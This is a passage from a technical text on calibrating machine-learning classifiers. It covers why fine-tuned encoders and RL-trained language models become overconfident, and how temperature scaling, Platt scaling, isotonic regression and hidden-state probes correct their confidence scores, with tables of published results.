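| 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

Accuracy on the new messages is 80% in every row. From row to row, the training loss falls, but the confidence moves away from 80% and the loss on new messages rises. In the last row, the condition in the theorem holds almost exactly on the training messages but not on the new ones, where dividing the logits by three would lower the loss.

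Guo and colleagues documented this pattern in 2017, mainly in image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network of a 1998 design had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network had an average confidence well above its accuracy. They do not claim to have shown causes, but they found that ECE grew substantially when they increased either the depth or the width of such networks alone. ECE fell as they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights that restrains the growth of the logits, and kept falling well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

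Their most direct evidence comes from training one 110-layer network. After 250 passes through the training set, they cut the learning rate to a tenth, and both the error rate and the log loss on test images immediately dropped. The test log loss then rose, while the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. The most accurate version of such a network is therefore overconfident. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) attribute the wide variation in classifiers' calibration to the fact that people who train classifiers watch the error rate and often continue after the test loss has begun to rise. People who pretrain language models watch the loss itself and stop before it rises.

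A fine-tuned transformer starts from pretrained weights and may pass through its examples only a few times, so the results for image networks do not necessarily apply to it. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, ran a closer test by fine-tuning an encoder of about 395 million parameters to sort support messages by topic, department, urgency and similar attributes. They compared 4 passes through the data with 54 when training on 143 labelled messages, and 4 passes with 20 when training on 564.

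| Labelled messages | Passes | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 4 | 74.3% | 0.067 |
| 143 | 54 | 76.2% | 0.206 |
| 564 | 4 | 78.7% | 0.053 |
| 564 | 20 | 80.6% | 0.131 |

Neither gain in accuracy was statistically significant, but ECE tripled in one case and more than doubled in the other. ECE rose even though the training program uses a loss designed for calibration and then rescales the logits on a tenth of the labelled messages. With 143 messages, that tenth is only 14, which is too few for a reliable correction. The comparison uses one run per setting, and a language model wrote all the messages and their labels, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

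### Fine-tuned encoders on familiar and unfamiliar text

The standard reference for text is *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020). It fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks and tested each model on new examples from the same dataset and on a second dataset from a different source. The first task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models were trained on SNLI and also tested on MNLI, which covers other genres of text. The second task is to recognise paraphrases, and the models were trained on pairs of Quora questions and also tested on pairs of tweets. The third task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a described situation from four candidates. The models were trained on SWAG and also tested on HellaSWAG, which was designed to be hard for pretrained models. The results are averages over five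 fine-tuning runs, with ECE computed from ten bins.

| Training data and second test | Model | Accuracy, same source | ECE, same source | Accuracy, second test | ECE, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, then MNLI | BERT | 90.0% | 0.025 | 73.5% | 0.070 |
| SNLI, then MNLI | RoBERTa | 91.2% | 0.019 | 78.8% | 0.036 |
| Quora, then Twitter | BERT | 90.3% | 0.027 | 87.6% | 0.085 |
| Quora, then Twitter | RoBERTa | 91.1% | 0.023 | 86.7% | 0.096 |
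| SWAG, then HellaSWAG | BERT | 79.4% | 0.025 | 34.5% | 0.126 |
| SWAG, then HellaSWAG | RoBERTa | 82.5% | 0.018 | 41.7% | 0.119 |

These models are therefore not overconfident on familiar data. An ECE of 0.02 to 0.03 is no worse than that of the Weather Bureau's rain forecasts. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* cites Desai and Durrett's study as evidence that BERT-style models are poorly calibrated, but only the study's results on the second datasets support that claim. Calibration error on those datasets was about two to seven times as high as on familiar data. It rose even without a large drop in accuracy. On the tweets, BERT's ECE tripled although its accuracy fell by less than three points.

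Pretraining seems to have helped calibration. Desai and Durrett also trained two smaller networks without a pretrained transformer. On HellaSWAG, where all four models did badly, these two had ECEs of 0.20 and 0.40.

More recent measurements are less favourable, even on familiar data. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, fine-tuned two multilingual encoders to label social media posts as joy, sadness, anger or fear, using up to ten datasets in five languages. The two encoders had average ECEs of 0.129 and 0.134 on test posts from the dataset used for training, and 0.226 and 0.195 on the other datasets.

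Some of this could be noise, since the smallest test set has only 163 posts for 15 bins. Noise is unlikely to explain most of it, though, because temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a single fitted number (the temperature), reduced the ECE on familiar data to about 0.05. A temperature of 1 leaves the logits unchanged, and a higher one means they were more oversized. The temperature averaged 2.8 for the emotion encoders. In Desai and Durrett's experiments, it was between 0.99 and 1.39 on familiar data and reached 3.61 on unfamiliar data.

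The amount of training data may account for part of the difference between the two studies. SNLI contains more than half a million sentence pairs, while the largest emotion dataset had 24,802 training posts and at least three had fewer than 1,500. The models and the difficulty of the tasks also differ, and nobody has varied only the amount of data across this range. Khan and Misri found no steady trend over a much smaller range. ECE moved between 0.04 and 0.10 as the training set grew from 143 to 2,818 messages, with four passes over the data at each size. More data did not improve the calibration of a simpler model either, a logistic regression on counts of words and character sequences, which had an ECE of 0.123 with 143 messages and 0.159 with all 2,818.

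Fine-tuned encoders can also be underconfident. In Khan and Misri's experiment, models trained on clean labels were about 7 percentage points too confident. When they replaced 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones, average confidence on correctly labelled test messages fell to 12 points below accuracy, and with 40% wrong labels it was 24 points below. Log loss pushes confidence towards the share of training labels that agree with the prediction. When many training labels are wrong, that share is lower than the model's accuracy on correctly labelled messages. However, the final rescaling also used partly wrong labels, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

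### Language models and reinforcement learning

A program can also get a confidence from a prompted language model by reading the probability the model gives each label. Piccolo and colleagues tried this with two small general models, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B, without training them on the emotion data. The models had ECEs of 0.104 and 0.074, respectively, lower than those of the fine-tuned encoders. Three "decision models", which are commercial or open systems built to return a probability for each option in a list, scored between 0.088 and 0.098. The encoders were more accurate on familiar data, so none of these better-calibrated systems was clearly better overall there. The encoders' Brier scores were similar to those of the decision models and much better than that of Qwen3.5-2B.

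The theorem on proper losses suggests why language models start out well calibrated. Pretraining minimises log loss on a vast amount of text, and engineers stop before the loss on held-out text rises. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered directly, and size made no significant difference.

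Training after pretraining often worsened calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the model Mistral 7B: the pretrained one, one fine-tuned on example answers with log loss, and one trained further on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The preference-trained version, whose loss was not proper, was significantly miscalibrated. The other two were better calibrated, so fine-tuning with log loss, which is proper, did little harm here. Step-by-step reasoning also disturbed calibration, sometimes by making models underconfident, as with pretrained models that reasoned before answering maths problems.

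Reinforcement learning usually replaces log loss with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a message is about a duplicate charge with probability 0.6 and a refund with probability 0.4. If the model picks its label at random with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the expected reward is

$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p$$

Reporting the true probabilities gives an average reward of 0.52, while always choosing "duplicate charge" gives 0.60. The reward is a linear function of $p$, so its maximum is at $p = 1$, however uncertain the message is. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that a model gets the maximum reward by putting all its probability on a single correct answer. Spreading the probability over several correct answers would give the same reward, but most classification tasks have only one.

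The effect also appeared during training with GRPO, a common method that samples a group of answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Qwen3-8B's mean confidence on competition maths problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of its calibration error due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though such training generally improves accuracy.

The closest evidence for classification comes from Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They trained Qwen3 models on 500 examples of a task, using either supervised fine-tuning, which minimises log loss on the correct label, or GRPO. The two tasks were answering multiple-choice common-sense questions and classifying messages as safe or unsafe. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy, then ECE.

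| Task and model size | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, 1.7 billion | 67.5%, 0.299 | 68.6%, 0.074 | 73.7%, 0.244 |
| Common sense, 8 billion | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 |
| Moderation, 1.7 billion | 82.2%, 0.162 | 83.7%, 0.035 | 87.8%, 0.122 |
| Moderation, 8 billion | 81.8%, 0.173 | 88.1%, 0.039 | 88.8%, 0.107 |

GRPO produced more accurate models than supervised fine-tuning, but they were less well calibrated. ECE fell slightly during GRPO training, but Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of the drop to higher accuracy, since nearly all the confidences stayed close to 1. The starting models were already very overconfident, probably because the released versions of Qwen3 had been through similar training. The experiment therefore shows that GRPO does not remove overconfidence, and the maths results show that GRPO can increase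 it. Yaldiz and colleagues also picked the best version of each model by its results on the test set, which may make both methods look better than they are.

The models trained with GRPO reasoned in writing before giving a label, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Further tests suggest that the written reasoning causes much of the overconfidence. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 reasoned answers per question from the starting models, between 94.6% and 99.9% of the final labels had a probability above 0.99, whether they were right or wrong. They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that led to a different label. The model switched to that label in at least 92% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The final label's probability therefore reflects how clearly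 the preceding text points to that label, and says little about whether it is correct.

Reinforcement learning does not have to cause overconfidence. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of chance events, with a reward based on the log-likelihood of the outcome, which is a proper scoring rule. Models trained with the GRPO algorithm were still highly overconfident, but those trained with PPO or RLOO were well calibrated. The paper attributes the difference to GRPO's division of each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

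A proper scoring rule can also supplement the reward for correct answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes one such method, RLCR, in which the model states a confidence along with its answer and receives a reward that depends on both. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR improved calibration but lowered accuracy compared with plain GRPO. They avoided most of that drop by rewarding the text of the answer and the stated confidence separately. For classification, Yaldiz and colleagues added a log loss on the final label, with equal targets for all labels when the answer was wrong. This lowered the ECE of the smallest model on the moderation task from 0.122 to 0.087, still well above the 0.035 from supervised fine-tuning.

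### Preventing overconfidence during training

For an ordinary classifier, the simplest precaution is to stop training when the log loss on held-out examples stops falling. Stopping then would have left Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network with a higher error rate than it reached with further training. *Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) instead proposes training the final layer with a lower learning rate than the rest of the network. In its experiments, this calibrated image classifiers about as well as correcting the outputs afterwards, or better, but the method was not tested on text.

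A more common remedy is label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct label from 1 to, say, 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other labels. With four intents, each wrong label gets a target of 0.033. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by $\ln(0.9/0.033)$, or about 3.3, and widening the gap further increases the loss.

Desai and Durrett tried label smoothing on BERT and RoBERTa. On HellaSWAG, it reduced RoBERTa's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.119 to 0.021 and BERT's from 0.126 to 0.057. On new examples from the training datasets, where both models had been well calibrated, it raised the ECE from about 0.02 to between 0.06 and 0.10. The amount of smoothing is fixed before training, so it doesn't depend on how often the network will be right on the messages it later receives.

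## Correcting the output scores after training

An engineer can correct an overconfident classifier by fitting a small function that turns its scores into better confidences. This leaves the network's weights unchanged and takes less work than retraining. Fitting the function requires a calibration set, a collection of labelled messages that the network did not train on. *Probability calibration*, a guide in the documentation for the widely used machine learning library scikit-learn, explains that a classifier does better on its training messages than on new ones, so a correction fitted to the training messages would leave the confidences too close to 0 or 1.

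Platt scaling and temperature scaling apply a formula with one or two adjustable numbers to the output scores. Histogram binning and isotonic regression replace each confidence with the share of predicted labels that were correct at similar confidences.

### Platt scaling

Platt (1999) wanted probabilities from support vector machines, which output a score for each input but no probability. His method passes the score $s$ through an S-shaped curve:

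$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}$$

The number $a$ stretches or shrinks the scores and $b$ shifts them. A program chooses the values that minimise log loss on the calibration set. The formula predicts a yes-or-no outcome. For a classifier with many labels, that outcome can be whether the top label is right, as Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) describe in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*. A natural score is then the log-odds of the confidence $c$, $s = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$.

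In the earlier example of 100 predictions, 85% of the labels with confidence 0.95 were right, as were 65% of those with confidence 0.70. The best fit is $a = 0.53$ and $b = 0.17$. A confidence of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94, which become 0.53 × 2.94 + 0.17 = 1.73, or a probability of 0.85. A confidence of 0.70 becomes 0.65. Two parameters can match two groups exactly, but with more groups the fit is usually approximate.

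The curve has exactly the right shape if the scores of right labels and those of wrong labels follow two bell curves of equal width. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) points out that this may not hold in practice and adds a term in $s^2$ to allow for bell curves of different widths. The curve then has three numbers to fit, which is still few enough that overfitting is unlikely.

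Platt also guarded against small calibration sets by moving the targets slightly away from 1 and 0. In the version that Lin, Lin and Weng set out in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, with $N_+$ right labels and $N_-$ wrong ones, the targets are

$$t_+ = \frac{N_+ + 1}{N_+ + 2}, \qquad t_- = \frac{1}{N_- + 2}$$

If all 100 labels in a calibration set are right, every target is 101/102, and the fitted curve gives every message a confidence of 0.99 instead of 1.

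### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a message logits of 4, 1 and 0 for three intents. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the confidence is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94. At $T = 2$ the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1, and the confidence falls to 0.74. The predicted label never changes, because dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in order. As $T$ grows, the confidence approaches $1/K$, and as $T$ approaches zero, it approaches 1.

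With two labels, temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the shift $b$, as Roitman notes. In the example of 100 predictions, with "right" and "wrong" as the two labels, the best temperature is 1.66. It turns 0.95 into 0.85 and 0.70 into 0.62, so temperature scaling with one parameter does almost as well as Platt scaling with two.

A program finds $T$ by minimising log loss on the calibration set, which takes a fraction of a second. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this loss is convex in $1/T$, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the lowest point. They also show that at the best temperature, the average log loss on the calibration set equals the implied loss, which is the average log loss the network would have if its probabilities were true. An overconfident network's actual loss is higher than its implied loss, so the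 program raises $T$ until the two are equal.

They also identify a case in which the method fails. If the classifier makes no errors on the calibration set, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and every predicted label gets a confidence of almost 1. A classifier that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making no errors on a calibration set of 100 messages. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the correction can never raise confidence, or smoothing the targets as Platt did.

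Mattei and Loureiro also show how temperature affects uncertainty, which they measure by entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. Raising the temperature always raises the entropy of a message's probabilities, unless they are already equal. For the logits 4, 1 and 0, raising $T$ from 1 to 2 raises the entropy from 0.27 to 0.75. Among all sets of probabilities with an entropy of 0.75, the rescaled ones are the closest to the originals by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Temperature scaling therefore adds a chosen amount of uncertainty while changing the network's probabilities as little as possible. These results don't guarantee that a single temperature will calibrate a given classifier, and Mattei and Loureiro say that the success of temperature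 scaling in practice is still largely unexplained.

Guo and colleagues also tried more flexible formulas. Vector scaling gives each label its own multiplier and shift, and matrix scaling lets every new logit depend on all the old ones. Both can change the predicted label. Mattei and Loureiro prove that any correction that is linear in the logits and never changes the top label must give the same probabilities as temperature scaling. Matrix scaling also has far more parameters to fit. With 150 intents it has 22,650, which is more than most calibration sets could support.

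### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning groups the calibration messages by confidence score, as in a reliability diagram. A new message's corrected score is the share of calibration messages in its bin that the classifier labeled correctly. In the example of 100 predictions, with one bin around 0.95 and another around 0.70, the corrected scores are again 0.85 and 0.65. The engineer chooses the number of bins and whether they have equal widths or hold equal numbers of messages.

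The bins can produce odd results when they hold few messages. Suppose four bins of 20 messages have these results:

| Average confidence | Right labels | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 15 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 13 of 20 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Histogram binning gives messages in the third bin a lower confidence than those in the second, although the network was more confident about them. The reversal may be due to chance. Isotonic regression rules it out by requiring that the corrected confidence never fall as the original one rises. Subject to that condition, it minimises the squared difference between corrected confidence and outcome:

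$$\min_{f} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(f(c_i) - r_i\bigr)^2 \quad \text{with } f(c_i) \le f(c_j) \text{ whenever } c_i \le c_j$$

In the table, the solution merges the two middle bins, which together have 28 correct labels out of 40. In practice, the method starts from individual messages and merges neighbours until the order is right, so the data determine the number and width of the steps.

### How much labelled data each method needs

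The number of calibration messages limits how precisely a method can set each confidence. *The Verification Tax* (2026) derives the precision of a fitted temperature for a score with two outcomes. With $m$ messages and a true temperature near 1, the standard error of $T$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m \, E[c(1-c)s^2]}}$$

where $s$ is again the log-odds of $c$. If every confidence is 0.9 and $m$ is 100, the temperature is typically off by 0.15, which moves a confidence of 0.9 by about 0.03. A single histogram bin with 100 messages and an accuracy of 90% is just as imprecise. But histogram binning needs 100 messages in every bin, so ten bins need 1,000 messages to be as precise as one temperature fitted to 100.

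Kumar and colleagues show that, in general, a formula with a few parameters needs a number of messages proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ to reach a calibration error of $\epsilon$, while histogram binning with $B$ bins needs a number proportional to $B/\epsilon^2$. The result for formulas assumes that some setting of the parameters can reach that error, since more data won't help if none can.

*The Verification Tax* adds that a temperature is easier to estimate when errors are rare, but its own formula implies the opposite for very accurate classifiers. At a confidence of 0.99, the standard error of a temperature estimated from 100 messages rises from 0.15 to 0.22, although an error of 0.22 changes the confidence by only about 0.01.

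scikit-learn recommends Platt scaling for small calibration sets and expects isotonic regression to do as well or better with more than about 1,000 examples. Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Neural Networks Using Splines*, fit a smooth curve to the running count of right labels, with messages in order of confidence, and use its slope as the corrected confidence. They describe calibration sets in the thousands as usual for this.

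Judging by these figures, Platt or temperature scaling is the better choice for a business with a few hundred labelled messages. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of correction methods, describes a compromise, ensemble temperature scaling, which mixes the output of temperature scaling with that of other simple corrections to limit overfitting on small datasets.

### Results on text

In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared the methods on four text datasets: news articles in 20 categories (20 News), news articles in 8 categories (Reuters), and film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), once with two grades and once with five. The classifiers were small networks that predate BERT. The table gives ECE with 15 bins.

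| Dataset | Calibration texts | Uncorrected | Temperature | Histogram | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 News | 2,259 | 0.0802 | 0.0411 | 0.0360 | 0.0552 |
| Reuters | 1,097 | 0.0085 | 0.0091 | 0.0175 | 0.0115 |
| SST, two grades | 872 | 0.0663 | 0.0184 | 0.0193 | 0.0165 |
| SST, five grades | 1,101 | 0.0671 | 0.0256 | 0.0209 | 0.0165 |

Temperature scaling roughly halved ECE on 20 News and cut it by more than half on both versions of SST. On Reuters, where the classifier was already well calibrated, ECE rose by 0.0006, which means little on 2,189 test articles. On each text dataset, at least one other method had a lower ECE than temperature scaling. The paper's well-known finding that temperature scaling beats more complex methods comes mainly from its image datasets. Matrix scaling raised ECE on 20 News to 0.0910, probably because it had 420 parameters to fit.

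Desai and Durrett found that a fitted temperature reduced the ECE of BERT and RoBERTa on familiar data from about 0.02 to about 0.01. But for the versions trained with label smoothing, it raised ECE on familiar data in all six cases, for example from 0.064 to 0.087 for RoBERTa on SNLI.

The best temperature can also be below 1. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) corrected three overconfident classifiers with temperatures of 1.33, 1.39 and 1.45, then averaged their probabilities. The average was underconfident, probably because averaging lowers the top probability wherever the classifiers disagree. Applying a temperature of 0.886 to the average reduced its ECE from 0.0063 to 0.0033. The Brier score stayed at 0.0833, so the gain was very small.

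Temperature scaling does badly when the confidence is a single number for "right" and most answers are wrong. With two outcomes, even an infinite temperature lowers a confidence only to 0.5. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) tested corrections on confidences that language models state in words. For Llama-3.2-3B on the question set PopQA, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.568 to 0.302, while Platt scaling, which can also shift the scores, reduced it to 0.008. If every confidence fell to 0.5 and a fifth of the answers were right, the ECE would still be about 0.30. On the MMLU test, where the uncorrected ECE was only 0.176, temperature scaling reduced it to 0.021, slightly better than Platt scaling's 0.026.

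*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports a similar failure, with an ECE up to 0.19 higher under temperature scaling than under Platt scaling. It concludes that engineers rarely have reason to fit only a temperature, since temperature scaling is a special case of Platt scaling. This relationship holds for a single right-or-wrong score. For a classifier with three or more labels, however, applying a temperature to all the logits can produce confidences that no function of the top confidence could.

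Published calibration errors for both methods may be too low. Kumar and colleagues applied Platt scaling to an image classifier and measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but at least twice that with narrower bins. Errors in opposite directions had cancelled inside the wide bins. Histogram binning avoids this problem because it outputs only a few distinct values, so a tester can check each one directly. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021) cites a proof that any calibration guarantee that makes no assumptions about the data requires some form of binning.

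Kumar and colleagues therefore combine the two approaches. Their method fits a formula such as Platt's, sorts the corrected confidences into bins with equal numbers of examples, and outputs the average corrected confidence in each bin. The corrected confidences within a bin vary less than the outcomes, which are all 0 or 1, so the average confidence is more precise than the share of correct labels. On ImageNet, with 100 bins, the method had a fifth of the calibration error of histogram binning.

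### How one temperature can change the order of messages

A temperature keeps the order of the labels for each message, but it does not always keep the order of the messages by confidence. Let $g_j$ be the difference between the top logit and the logit of another label $j$. The confidence is then

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j} e^{-g_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all labels except the top one. With two labels there is only one difference, and a message with a larger difference has a higher confidence at every temperature. With three labels there are two differences, and the temperature affects how much each one counts.

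Mattei and Loureiro show that a program can apply a temperature without the logits, by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the sum of the results. At $T = 2$ this means taking square roots. Suppose a classifier gives message A probabilities of 0.60, 0.399 and 0.001, and message B probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. At $T = 2$, the highest probability falls to about 0.54 for A and 0.47 for B.

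| Message | Square roots | Total | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.775, 0.632, 0.032 | 1.438 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.787, 0.436, 0.436 | 1.659 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Message B has higher confidence than message A before the temperature is raised, and lower confidence afterwards. A's top label has one strong competitor and one negligible one, while B's has two moderate ones. At low temperatures, confidence depends mainly on how far the top logit is above the next highest, while at high temperatures it depends mainly on how far the top logit is above the others on average.

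A business that deferred only the message with the lower confidence score would send A to the large model before the correction and B after it. The formula does not determine which choice is better. The earlier result that the AUROC stays unchanged applies to corrections that preserve the order of the scores. Temperature scaling with three or more labels can change this order, so an engineer who fits a temperature should measure the AUROC again.

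Platt scaling of the top confidence keeps the order of messages as long as $a$ is positive. Isotonic regression creates ties but never reverses two messages, while histogram binning can create ties and reverse messages. These properties hold only if the engineer corrects the top confidence alone. scikit-learn instead applies Platt scaling and isotonic regression to each label separately and then rescales the results to sum to one, which can change the predicted label. Guo and colleagues found that binning each label separately tended to reduce accuracy.

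### Limits of correcting the scores

All these methods give the same corrected confidence to any two messages with the same logits, even if the classifier is much more likely to be right about one than the other. They cannot reduce the resulting error, called grouping loss, because doing so requires information about the message that the logits do not contain.

A correction is also reliable only for messages like those in the calibration set. Guo and colleagues state this as an assumption, and Desai and Durrett's results show what happens when it fails. They fitted a temperature on data from the training source and applied it to a second dataset. They also report the temperature that would have suited the second dataset. These are the results for RoBERTa:

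| Training data and second test | Fitted temperature | Temperature suited to second test | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, then MNLI | 1.16 | 1.25 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| Quora, then Twitter | 1.39 | 2.79 | 0.096 | 0.079 |
| SWAG, then HellaSWAG | 1.10 | 2.77 | 0.119 | 0.112 |

On MNLI, the fitted temperature was close to the right one, and the correction removed more than half of the error. On the other two datasets, the right temperature was at least twice as high as the fitted one, and most of the error remained. A business whose customers start writing about new subjects would need fresh labelled messages to find the right temperature. Even then, the same temperature would apply to old and new subjects, although the classifier might be overconfident only about the new ones.

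## Calibrated classifiers fitted to hidden states

Fitting a new classifier to the representation can reduce grouping loss, unlike rescaling the logits, because the representation may contain information about the message that the logits lack. *CalArena* does not count this as post-hoc calibration because it treats any use of a network's internal quantities as modifying the model. Like rescaling, however, this approach leaves the network's weights fixed and needs a calibration set.

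### Label probes and correctness probes

A probe can predict either the label or whether the network's own label is right. A label probe, such as Rafe and Das's logistic regression on a sentence encoder, has one output per intent and may choose a different label from the network's.

A correctness probe keeps the network's label and supplies only the confidence. To build one, an engineer runs the network on labelled messages, records a 1 for each label that is right and a 0 for each that is wrong, and fits a classifier that predicts this number from the representation $h$:

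$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The two designs need different amounts of data. With 150 intents and 768 features, a label probe has about 115,000 weights, while a correctness probe has 769. But a correctness probe can learn only from the contrast between the classifier's right and wrong predictions, and a classifier with 96% accuracy makes only about 40 errors on 1,000 labelled messages.

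### Choosing a layer and combining the tokens

The engineer first runs the frozen network over the labelled messages and stores the hidden states of every candidate layer. Each layer has one vector per token, which the engineer reduces to a single vector by picking one token or by pooling (combining several). The engineer then fits a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights to one part of the messages, chooses the layer and the strength of the penalty by the log loss on a second part, and measures ECE and AUROC on a third. Measuring them on the second part would make the classifier look better than it is, because the layer that scores best out of thirty does so partly by chance.

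Middle layers usually give the best calibration. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted correctness probes to two language models that reason before answering factual questions. Calibration and ranking were best about 60 to 65% of the way through each network, and results on unfamiliar question sets got worse in layers closer to the output. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) found that calibration error in five open models was lowest around layers 16 to 24 and higher in the final layers.

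In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) got a different result on the multiple-choice test MMLU, where the last third of the layers did slightly better than the middle third. They scored how useful the resulting decisions were, as well as calibration. They also used random forests, which average many decision trees, as probes and gave them the model's output probability as an extra input. An engineer therefore has good reason to try several layers.

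The choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) compared the vector at the answer token with an average over the question and answer tokens. On MMLU, the answer token alone gave an AUROC of 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.83 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.72 and 0.73 for the average. Xi and colleagues tried seven positions and found that the last token before the answer was always close to the best.

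If a model writes out an answer, the probe can also run before the model starts writing, which saves computation but gives the probe less information. On factual questions, Kale measured an average ECE of 0.161 for probes run before the answer and 0.104 for probes run after it. The later probe required 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation because the model had to finish its answer first.

A probe can also learn which tokens and layers to use. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) attached label probes to a frozen Llama-3.2-3B to detect harmful requests. The probes use hidden states the model already computes when it starts to reply, so no second model has to run, and the program can stop a reply before the user sees any of it. The table gives F1 scores on WildGuardMix, which has about 89,000 safe and harmful examples.

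| Input to the classifier | Added parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for the first token of the reply | 130,000 | 83.8% |
| All tokens and layers, fixed average or maximum | 3,000 | 82.8% |
| All tokens and layers, one learned weight for each | 100,000 | 86.0% |
| All tokens and layers, combined by attention | 35 million | 88.6% |

WildGuard, a separate safety model with 7 billion parameters, scored 88.9%. Fixed pooling did slightly worse than the logits, so access to every hidden state helps little if the probe averages the relevant ones with the rest. Meyoyan and Del Corro report F1 and accuracy but not calibration, so it is unclear whether the largest probe's confidences are reliable.

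### Why logistic regression tends to be calibrated

The case for logistic regression comes from the conditions that hold where its loss is lowest. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the network's label for message $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $s_i = w \cdot h_i + b$ be the probe's score. The average log loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\ln\bigl(1 + e^{s_i}\bigr) - y_i s_i\Bigr]$$

The derivative of each term with respect to $s_i$ is $p_i - y_i$, the residual. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to the constant $b$ and every weight $w_j$ are zero, which gives

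$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i) = 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)\,h_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{for every feature } j$$

The first equation makes the average confidence equal to the accuracy on the messages used for fitting. Together, the two equations make the residuals uncorrelated with every feature. If a feature is 1 for messages that mention a card and 0 for all others, the average confidence on the messages that mention a card must equal the accuracy on those messages. Most real features vary continuously, and for them the equations rule out a linear trend in the residuals.

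The residuals are also uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the features, including the score $s_i$. Fitting Platt scaling to the probe's scores on the same messages would therefore give $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because logistic regression already includes this correction. For a label probe, the equations hold for each label separately, so the average probability of "refund status" equals the share of messages with that label.

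In the earlier example of grouping loss, the classifier was right about 95% of one kind of message and 65% of the other. If one feature of the representation is 1 for the first kind and 0 for the second, the fitted probe has a constant of 0.62 and a weight of 2.33, which give the correct confidence for each kind.

These equations do not guarantee calibration at every level of confidence. The logistic curve in Błasiok and colleagues' counterexample satisfies both, yet gives a probability of about 0.8 where the true probability is 0.5. A representation with hundreds of features allows a much more flexible fit, which makes this kind of error less likely but requires estimating hundreds of weights.

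### When labels are scarce

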